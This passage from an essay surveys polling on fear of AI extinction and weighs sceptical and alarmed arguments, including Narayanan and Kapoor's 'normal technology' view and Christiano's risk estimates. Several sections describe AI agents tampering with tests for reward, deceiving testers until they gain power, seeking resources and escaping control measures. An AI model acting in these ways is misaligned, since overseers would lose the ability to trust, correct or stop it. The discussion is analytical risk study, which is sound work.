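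A data centre is close to home, and a local council can refuse permission for one. Its prominence therefore fits both the idea that extinction seems too distant and the idea that voters feel powerless to prevent it. But someone can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without having thought about extinction, so these votes are weak evidence of how many people fear it. Voters questioned after the election for Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) thought the cost of living, petrol prices and the Iran war had contributed most to the Republican defeat.

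### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason to doubt that poll answers reflect real opinions. In 1964 he analysed interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that most of the others were answering more or less at random, giving what he later called *non-attitudes*. The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague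 questions produce unstable answers even from people with real opinions.

People will also give opinions on things that don't exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered a view.

Some people's opinions on AI also seem unformed. *Trump and AI*, the survey of likely voters taken a week after Coxon's post, found that 29% were unsure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, while only 2% were unsure about his performance as president. Respondents who admit they are unsure don't distort a poll, but those who are equally unsure and answer anyway do.

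One set of results puts a limit on how many people answer at random. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), pollsters made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies two at a time:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
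| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Only 8% of voters chose no regulation over standards. People guessing at random would split evenly between the two, so at most about 16% were guessing. The answers were also consistent, with standards preferred to a ban and a ban preferred to no regulation. Most of these voters therefore weren't guessing, but they may have chosen whichever option sounded more careful, which takes very little thought about AI. Support for a ban, like support for a pause, depended heavily on the alternative offered.

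### Agreement, mood and careless answers

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured this in an experiment described in their 1981 book. They asked one group whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals. About 60% agreed with the first statement and about 57% with the second. The statements contradict each other, so if the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever one they heard.

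This matters most for polls based on a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked Americans both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it. Asking both ways guards against quirks of the word "agree", but both questions make it easy to say yes. A proper test would give half the sample the opposite statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority.

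Other answers express a mood. In Puck's *May 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 62% said the country was on the wrong track and 51% expected it to become less stable over the next year. Someone who feels that way may say that AI will probably destroy us without having a particular view about AI. Dislike of a politician can also affect answers. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans but only 10% of Democrats were unsure about Trump's AI policy, and 86% of Democrats disapproved of it. Democrats probably didn't know the policy that much better, so many of them were presumably giving their opinion of Trump.

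Finally, a few respondents will say yes to almost anything, as a joke or to finish quickly and collect their reward. Andrew Mercer, Courtney Kennedy and Scott Keeter described a 2022 experiment in which 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in online survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so such answers may account for some of the extra worry it found among young adults.

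Careless answers distort small percentages most. In a 2023 YouGov poll, one in ten respondents said that all nine listed causes of extinction concerned them, and some of them were surely sincere. But if a tenth of every sample carelessly said yes to everything, they would make up less than a quarter of the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned about AI, and more than a third of the 27% in The Argument's poll.

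### A check that the answers fail

AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that some technology will. The share of people concerned about technology in general should therefore be at least as high as the share concerned about AI.

In a survey that ended on 1 March 2026, YouGov found 41% of 2,177 adult citizens concerned that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% not concerned. A month later it found 45% concerned about AI alone. Since AI is a technology, the first figure for concern should be at least as high as the second. But the margins of error are about three and four points, so a four-point difference between two separate samples could easily be chance. The share who were *very* concerned was 14% for technology and 18% for AI, a difference at the edge of what chance would produce. Events in March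 might also have made people more worried, so this comparison shows very little on its own.

Nuclear weapons are a much harder test, because they are also a technology, and 66% of Americans were concerned about them in YouGov's 2023 survey. Three years is a long gap, but fear of nuclear war would have had to fall enormously for that 66% to be consistent with 41% for technology of every kind.

This is probably because people didn't think of bombs. The rest of the 2026 survey covered topics such as privacy, misinformation, attention spans and sleep, so people asked about "a technology" thought of something like a phone and answered about that. They may still have had opinions about nuclear weapons, since someone can sincerely fear nuclear war and not think of it when asked about technology. In the same way, a poll about AI partly measures what people think of when they hear "AI", which in 2026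 could be anything from a homework helper to a rogue superintelligence.

### Whether knowing more changes the answer

The March survey does not support the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from ignorance and lessens with familiarity. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned about a technology ending humanity and 51% were not. Fewer of them were undecided than in the whole sample, but those with a view split in much the same way. This is weak evidence, because "worked in technology" covers everyone from chip designers to sales staff.

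In a Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a public talk on 11 March 2026 to see how people respond to hearing the argument for extinction from AI at length. Nate Soares was also the speaker. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, and co-wrote the book being discussed, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

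Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Reporting this as a rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was, mostly because the ranges are so wide. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. If the changes had been random, about as many people would have gone down as up, so the talk probably persuaded some of them.

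Newcomers moved most:

| Said they already knew | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. The pattern is clearer among the rest, where people who had heard little before changed their minds easily and those who already knew the arguments had less reason to. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, after about an hour with one persuasive speaker and one questioner.

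The study has serious limits as evidence about the public. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unusually interested in the subject and probably unusually worried. Some may have given the answer the speaker would like, even anonymously, because they saw the same questions again straight after the talk. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, and no follow-up weeks later to see whether the change lasted. The middle range was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which people also tend to choose when they have no idea, so the median of 50% before the talk may partly reflect people who didn't know.

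Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject gave about the same probabilities as people who knew little. That too could result from who came, because someone who had studied the arguments and rejected them had little reason to buy the book or hear the talk.

Kestin and Soares also compared their audience's views on the Center for AI Safety statement with two earlier surveys. Agreement among the audience was 93% before the talk and 96% afterwards. YouGov had found that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The students were younger than the average voter and probably better informed, and young people are usually more worried about AI. Agreement bias may explain part of the thirty-point gap, since researchers have generally found it weaker among educated people. The two surveys were also a year apart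 and may have offered different answer options.

There is no good evidence that knowing more about AI makes people calmer, and only weak evidence, such as Bryson Gillette's flawed quiz, that it makes them more afraid. Hearing an advocate argue that AI is dangerous seems to raise worry, at least for an hour, though an hour with an able sceptic might well lower it.

### What better questions would look like

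A pollster who wanted to know what people really believe would ask about a definite outcome by a specific date. One question could be, "What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that AI will have caused the death of every human being by the end of 2036?" Another could ask about the chance of collapse by the same date, defined, for instance, as most people in the world having gone at least a year without reliable food, water or electricity because of AI. Asking both questions would separate fear of extinction from fear of collapse, which existing polls combine.

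Many people asked for a probability say 50% when they mean that they don't know, so a survey needs a separate "no idea" option. Most people also find it hard to express small chances, and someone who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand shouldn't have to choose between 0% and 1%. Asking about other risks as well helps with both problems. If a respondent gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036 and gives an asteroid 10% too, the AI figure can't be taken literally, because the chance of such an asteroid strike in ten years is minute. If the respondent instead gives the asteroid one in a million, the 10% for AI deserves more attention.

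People may worry about AI without being willing to pay for protection. A survey could test this by describing a programme of compulsory safety testing and telling respondents that it would cost their household $5, $50 or $500 a year, with the amount chosen at random. Support should fall as the price rises. If it doesn't, people are approving of safety in general, and the survey reveals little about what they would accept. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, raised a similar problem with its finding that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm, since the answer depends on whether they imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000.

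Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be the most useful improvement. YouGov's trend since 2023 uses a new sample each time, so a steady 45% could be the same worried people every year or different people who happened to feel gloomy that week. Two interviews would show how many people changed their answers, and a third would help to show why. By Converse's reasoning, if people are really changing their minds, their first and third answers should match less well than their first and second, whereas if they are answering at random, the gap between interviews should make no difference.

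A panel like this could also test the explanations for The Argument's result. Dana, the pharmacy manager, took her 10% estimate from Hubinger in September. If she says 10% again in March and 2% the following autumn, though nothing has happened to change her mind, her September answer was probably shallow. If she says 10% every time, and puts AI among her top issues as soon as a candidate offers a plan she thinks could work, she was never indifferent. And if people who expect a catastrophe by 2036 rank AI no higher than people who expect one in 2300, how far away they think it is can't be the main reason so few voters make AI a priority.

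## The case that the fear is an overreaction

Few who call the fear overblown think AI is harmless. Gary Marcus knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. Yet he warned in October that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation by the industry was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The psychologist Steven Pinker also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom (2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). These critics mainly dispute that AI is likely to end humanity or civilisation, and they can still want strict rules for it, as Marcus does.

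### AI as normal technology

The fullest statement of the sceptical view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They consider AI "normal" in the way electricity is, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They also think people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

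Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the gap between inventing a technology and using it. *Methods*, such as a better language model, can improve within months. *Applications*, the products that companies build from those methods, take longer. *Adoption* is slowest, because organisations have to change their habits, training and rules. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around the production line. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Since AI helps or harms people mainly once somebody deploys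 it, slow adoption should give society time to notice problems and fix them.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt prediction software, but one study found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. In the group's forecasts, the adopters who matter most are governments, armed forces and AI companies, and little stops an AI company from using its newest model for its own research.

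For most of the economy, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence. But the average pace of adoption matters little if one developer lets a dangerous system run its research. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis, so it offers little reassurance about one of the more obvious routes to collapse.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a more intelligent machine must be more powerful. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have far more of it than their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so improving it also makes its users more powerful, and they see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people working with AI. They accept that AI will probably keep growing more capable. But they argue that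 people will lose control only if they let capable systems acquire power, and they think society can prevent that. People who fear superintelligence doubt this, so they rely on alignment.

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, answers with the history of chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By around 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case because it rewards speed of calculation. The essay counters with the example of predicting protein shapes, where speed wasn't the obstacle. Accuracy had stalled at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. But biologists use AlphaFold as a tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor could cite it as an example too. Neither case shows whether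 people will still add anything to running a company or defending a power grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are many ways to control AI besides alignment, which means giving a model the right goals. Engineers can audit a system before release, monitor it afterwards, restrict its access to what the task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Organisations also try a system in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible started stealing them, its owner would switch it off long before it ran a factory. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track" in his slides for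 a World Bank event, which were also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

The robot is easy to catch because it isn't hiding anything, but a system that knew it was being tested might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call this an engineering problem in which the defenders have advantages, such as being able to inspect the model's internals. The AI Futures Project agrees that ordinary controls should help while AI is close to human level. But it thinks that using them against a much more capable system would be like relying on a secure web connection to keep out a national intelligence agency. Even with excellent computer security, spy agencies still check that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, and alignment is roughly the equivalent for AI. The dispute about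 control is therefore about how capable AI will become. The controls are probably good enough unless an AI far outperforms people who have AI to help them, in which case they could fail without much warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. They think nuclear war is different because no measurement will settle whether it happens. The AI Futures Project considers the distinction incoherent, because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the website Metaculus, the middle half of predictions for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also points out that in early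 March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions.

A speculative risk can still be large. Suppose someone gives the alarming theory of misalignment only a 20% chance of being right, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it is. That person should put the risk at 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, and can still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the risk may turn out to be zero.

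### The predictions that could count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that events could refute. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in both tasks, because most of the remaining error is due to chance.

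The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on forecasting accuracy to lie at the human level. It argues that someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but research has since found people who do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that they never thought the limit was fixed, and that better data and tools, including AI, will improve human forecasting too. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't give a decisive advantage to whoever can calculate most.

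According to *ai is not normal technology*, both predictions are already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. On persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it could tailor its arguments to the person. This evidence doesn't refute the predictions, because matching the best forecasters is not the same as outperforming them, and the people persuaded in the debates had nothing to lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. Still, both predictions look less likely to hold than they did in April 2025. An AI that was clearly ahead of the best human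 forecasting teams would be real evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability.

*AI as Normal Technology* also predicted that adoption would stay slow in high-stakes work. Rapid adoption there would count against the theory, but better models would not. The guide to the paper says a new breakthrough shouldn't make readers more sceptical, because the theory concerns what happens after invention. This is consistent, but it means that someone alarmed by the pace of AI research and someone reassured by the paper can both see the same news as confirming their view.

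Narayanan updated the argument in a July keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team had found that over about two years the accuracy of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, so a business could use it for those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably on any task, it is almost useless for unsupervised work.

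He said people should take seriously the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but that he wasn't losing sleep over it. The term can mean anything from software that tries many small changes and keeps those that work to AI that replaces all the world's AI researchers. He doesn't think superintelligence would follow automatically in either case, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for instance, need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years.

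That is a good reason to expect cures to arrive slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect harm to arrive slowly, because someone releasing an engineered virus would not need to run clinical trials first.

Narayanan also thought language models were nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great discoveries. This now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. *ai is not normal technology* had already cited an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and AI has since solved more famous problems. But mathematicians can check a proof, and Narayanan had said that AI does best where someone can check the answer.

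The most important part of the update is Narayanan's qualification that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that self-improvement might cause. Coxon and Hubinger fear just such a discontinuity. The framework therefore describes what will happen if they are wrong, and the case that they are wrong rests mostly on the claim about outside obstacles.

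### Self-improvement that loses something each time

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts more of the alarming story. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published by the end of March 2026, he expects coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress, and he grants that it almost seems a foregone conclusion that language models will keep speeding it up by themselves. But he argues that this self-improvement, though real, is lossy because friction uses up part of the gain.

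The total gain from AI self-improvement could depend heavily on whether each round adds more or less capability than the last. If the first round adds 10 units and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total gain is about 45 units after ten rounds and can never pass 50. If each round instead adds 110% as much as the last, the gain is about 159 units after ten rounds and keeps accelerating. Gains could shrink from round to round if agents duplicate each other's work or experiments have to wait for scarce computing power.

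Nobody has measured this ratio well enough to know whether it is above or below 100%, and it could change as AI takes over more of the research. Even a burst that levels off might carry AI well past what existing controls can handle. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts also contain no sudden jump, only very fast growth, and that such steep growth can be dangerous even when it is continuous.

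### From capable software to collapse

For an AI that has escaped control to bring down civilisation, roughly five things would have to happen:

- Developers build a system far more capable than the people and software guarding against it.
- The system pursues aims they did not intend, and they fail to notice in time.
- It obtains the money, computing power or access that it needs to do serious damage.
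- It disables electricity, food distribution or other vital systems on several continents before anyone can stop it.
- The damage outlasts the repairs, and institutions fail to recover for decades.

An AI directed by terrorists wouldn't need aims of its own, but the terrorists would still have to get past the other obstacles. Lambert doubts that developers will get so far ahead so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think the system would mainly be stopped when it tried to gain power, because organisations wouldn't hand vital systems to an untested AI, and the defences that keep out human hackers would help to keep out a rogue AI. Their policy of resilience, or being better able to withstand shocks, is meant to limit the damage if those defences fail.

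They do accept that one kind of collapse is possible. If a single company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, they write, its failure could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and a company that powerful "might take down civilization with it". They treat this as an argument against letting any company become so dominant.

Chains like this make catastrophe look unlikely. If each of the five events had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. But a system far more capable than its guards would also be better at deceiving them, getting access and resisting repairs, so the later events could be more likely. If the first event had a 50% chance and each of the rest 80%, the total would be about 20%. Other routes to collapse would add to the risk. Spelling out the steps helps find weak points, but the estimate depends almost entirely on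 the probabilities people choose.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but argues that even if it were hostile, someone would still have to explain how it gets from motive and ability to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation from anyone who expects extinction. He finds even the best attempt he knows, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, unconvincing on this point. He thinks such writers underrate human beings and know very little about how war works.

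Those who expect extinction often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. This is a fair answer to a demand for details, but it assumes that AI's advantage in the world would be as complete as a grandmaster's on the board. Unlike the beginner, people might be able to shut their opponent down or retreat to a remote island. *ai is not normal technology* gives a more concrete answer in biological weapons, since AI would only have to make a pathogen easier to design, and people could then produce and release it. An engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors, though, so this example supports fear of collapse better than fear of extinction. Marcus's challenge on extinction still lacks a detailed answer.

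### The charge of moral panic

Some critics study the alarm more than the technology and call it a *moral panic*. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a book on the British reaction to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the mods and rockers. He described a sequence in which the media exaggerate a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn those involved as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the panic.

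Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria in 1994:

- *Concern.* People are measurably more worried than before.
- *Hostility.* They turn against a group they hold responsible.
- *Consensus.* A substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real.
- *Disproportion.* The worry is greater than the danger warrants.
- *Volatility.* The worry flares up suddenly and then fades.

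Fear of AI meets some of these criteria better than others. Concern is widespread and there is a fair amount of consensus, but hostility is harder to judge. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but these leaders are rich and powerful, unlike the youths Cohen called "folk devils". The burst of attention after Coxon's post was volatile, but the underlying worry is less so, since about as many Americans were concerned about extinction in spring 2026 as in spring 2023.

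The charge depends on disproportion, which is by far the hardest element to show. A researcher who suspects a panic about crime can compare the headlines with crime statistics. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested other signs of disproportion, such as exaggerated figures or indifference to equally serious dangers. But the size of the danger from AI is itself in dispute, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare with the alarm.

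In 1986 the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington criticised *Policing the Crisis*, in which Stuart Hall and colleagues had treated British alarm about mugging in the 1970s as a moral panic. Waddington objected that they had no standard for a proportionate reaction, so they had assumed the alarm was excessive when they should have proved it. The same objection applies to calling the fear of AI a moral panic. Anyone who does so must first show by other means that the danger is small, and the label then adds very little.

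Past panics about technology lend some indirect support to the view that the fear is an overreaction, because they give people a reason to be wary of the next alarm. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle" of such panics. People become alarmed about a new technology's effect on the young, and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and before they have finished, the headlines are about a newer technology. One of Orben's examples is a 1941 study that classified more than half the children it examined as severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

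However, Orben's examples mostly concern children's minds and habits. Some warnings about physical dangers, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, were right, and governments acted on them decades late. Nobody has shown which group the warnings about AI belong to. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, say that there is no useful class of similar past events for estimating AI risk. If they are right, we can't conclude from past panics that this fear is mistaken.

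Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that AI also departs from Cohen's pattern. In the usual moral panic, outsiders raise the alarm about a marginal group, but much of the alarm about AI comes from the chief executives, scientists and investors of AI companies, and it concerns an imagined future version of their own products. Luccioni and LaCroix think this inverted panic makes a loose collection of software look like a single, immensely powerful being, which suits the companies. Their argument builds partly on Hall and colleagues, and Waddington's objection applies to it too. They define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds *objective* harm, but we can't use the harm AI has done so far to measure a danger that, if real, lies mostly in the future.

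### Fear as marketing

If the companies help spread the fear, they may be doing it for money. Four days after Coxon's post, Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Luccioni and LaCroix explain how fear could be profitable. A technology that can destroy civilisation must be extremely powerful, so warning people about it helps to advertise it. Fear may also lead to expensive licensing rules that only the largest companies can afford.

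In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who works with the AI Futures Project, replies that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. In 2013, when he had no job in technology, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

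Coxon's resignation is also good, though limited, evidence that he is sincere. The Anthropic shares he gave up had not yet vested, but Alexander thinks they were probably worth millions. Resigning would be an odd way to promote the company, especially just before its planned stock-market listing. The Next Web reports that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded by demanding that Anthropic pause the listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. But Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, and his resignation isn't evidence of the motives of executives who warn of extinction while keeping all their shares.

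Sincerity also doesn't make his warning well supported. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without giving specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. His post is good evidence of what some insiders believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

Marcus makes a better version of the argument that warnings about AI are marketing, because his version doesn't require anyone to be lying. He defended Coxon against false stories about his time at Anthropic, and he thinks at least some of the companies really believe what they say about extinction. But he complains that whenever people warn that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". That may be partly true, but investors had other reasons to put money into AI, including products that people pay for, and Marcus doesn't estimate how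 much the fear added.

He has also long found the insiders' behaviour hard to reconcile with their beliefs. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes him asking people who think the risk is real, "why are you working on this at all?" They usually answer that less careful rivals would otherwise build the technology first. That answer is convenient for them, but it could still be true. A vaccine maker profits from fear of a pandemic, which is a good reason to check its warnings with independent epidemiologists, but the profit is not evidence that the virus is harmless.

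## The case that the fear is proportionate or too weak

Some people who warn of an AI catastrophe have little to gain by doing so. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor who shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for work on neural networks. Paul Christiano wrote in the discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

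People who share this concern make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that a catastrophe is fairly likely, and the second is that the stakes are high enough to justify alarm even if it is unlikely. A sceptic who shows that a catastrophe is unlikely has answered only the first argument.

### Why a catastrophe might be fairly likely

The first argument has three premises. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. Nobody knows how to make sure a superintelligence would do what people want. And competition discourages any company from waiting until somebody does.

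Few people dispute the first premise, but many dispute how soon the companies will succeed. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He guesses it will take anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks six months of fully automated research might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that superintelligence would result. He calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks it suggests that automated research could overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Lambert disagrees with him mainly on this point, and expects friction to use up part of each gain.

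On the second premise, Christiano points out that companies train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests can either repair the program or tamper with the tests. If nobody notices the tampering, training rewards it, and the agent becomes more likely to do it again. A much more capable agent might get its reward by deceiving its supervisors or taking control away from them. Christiano says recent incidents suggest this danger is more than theoretical.

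*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), collects other reasons to expect trouble. A system can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind. More money, more computing power and protection from being switched off help with nearly any goal, so a system may seek them whatever its final goal is. People also can't state exactly what they value, and an approximation may fail when a powerful system pursues it too hard, just as a school that aims only for good exam results may stop teaching anything else. Even if developers specify the right goal, the system may learn a different one.

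These are reasons why alignment could fail, but they don't show how often it would. Growiec and Prettner say there is only one way to get an AI's goals right and many ways to get them wrong, but counting the ways doesn't give a probability. Almost all airliners fly, even though there are far more ways to assemble one wrongly than rightly.

Aircraft engineers, however, could learn from crashes. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that nobody would get a second try with a superintelligence, because one that had taken control wouldn't let anyone reprogram it. Much of the first argument therefore depends on whether weaker systems give engineers enough practice. Engineers can prepare for a superintelligence that goes wrong in the same ways as its predecessors, but the practice could make them overconfident if weaker systems only pretend to behave well.

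The third premise is about the rivalry that insiders give as their reason for carrying on. Every company might be better off if they all slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone. Growiec and Prettner add that an agreement within the United States would still fail if China ignored it. Christiano also wants national and international coordination, but he thinks a single developer can do a lot, including slowing down. He doesn't believe the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

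The OpenAI Foundation has put him on its safety and security committee, which has the formal power to halt a model's release. But in the scenario he fears most, the dangerous acceleration happens inside a company before it releases anything.

### How far the pessimists disagree

Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years. They are not estimates of the risk of extinction. He describes them as a rough statement of his beliefs and doesn't claim to have a model behind them.

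Growiec and Prettner list Bengio at 20% and Yudkowsky at above 95%. Part of that gap comes from what each figure assumes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Christiano's 15% allows for the chance that nobody builds one in the next three years. If he thought there was a 50% chance of superintelligence by then, his figure would imply a 30% chance of catastrophe once it existed. That is still far below near-certainty, so he and Yudkowsky also disagree about how hard alignment is.

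Bengio differs from Yudkowsky and Soares in another way. He thinks the main danger comes from AI that pursues goals in the world, and he has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting on its own. If he is right, companies could avoid much of the risk by building this kind of AI instead.

Growiec and Prettner use a simple formula to show how people can reach such figures:

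p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. The chance that its goals are wrong from the start is p₃. If they start out right, p₄ is the chance that they later go wrong and nobody can correct them. Someone who sets all four at 50% gets a p(doom) of about 19%, close to Bengio's estimate. Someone who sets p₁ at 100%, p₂ and p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50% gets about the same result. The first person is unsure whether such AI will arrive, while the second is sure it will but thinks people will probably stay in charge. They would probably want different policies despite their similar p(doom). Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs as illustrations, and nobody has asked Bengio for his.

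The first argument makes a substantial risk credible, but it doesn't establish 15% or any other figure. Its weakest step is from "nobody knows how to align a superintelligence" to "a superintelligence would probably be misaligned".

### Why a small chance could be enough

The second argument doesn't need that step. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues roughly as follows:

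1. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. When one kind of mistake costs far more than the other, the people who risk making the costlier mistake should bear the burden of proof.
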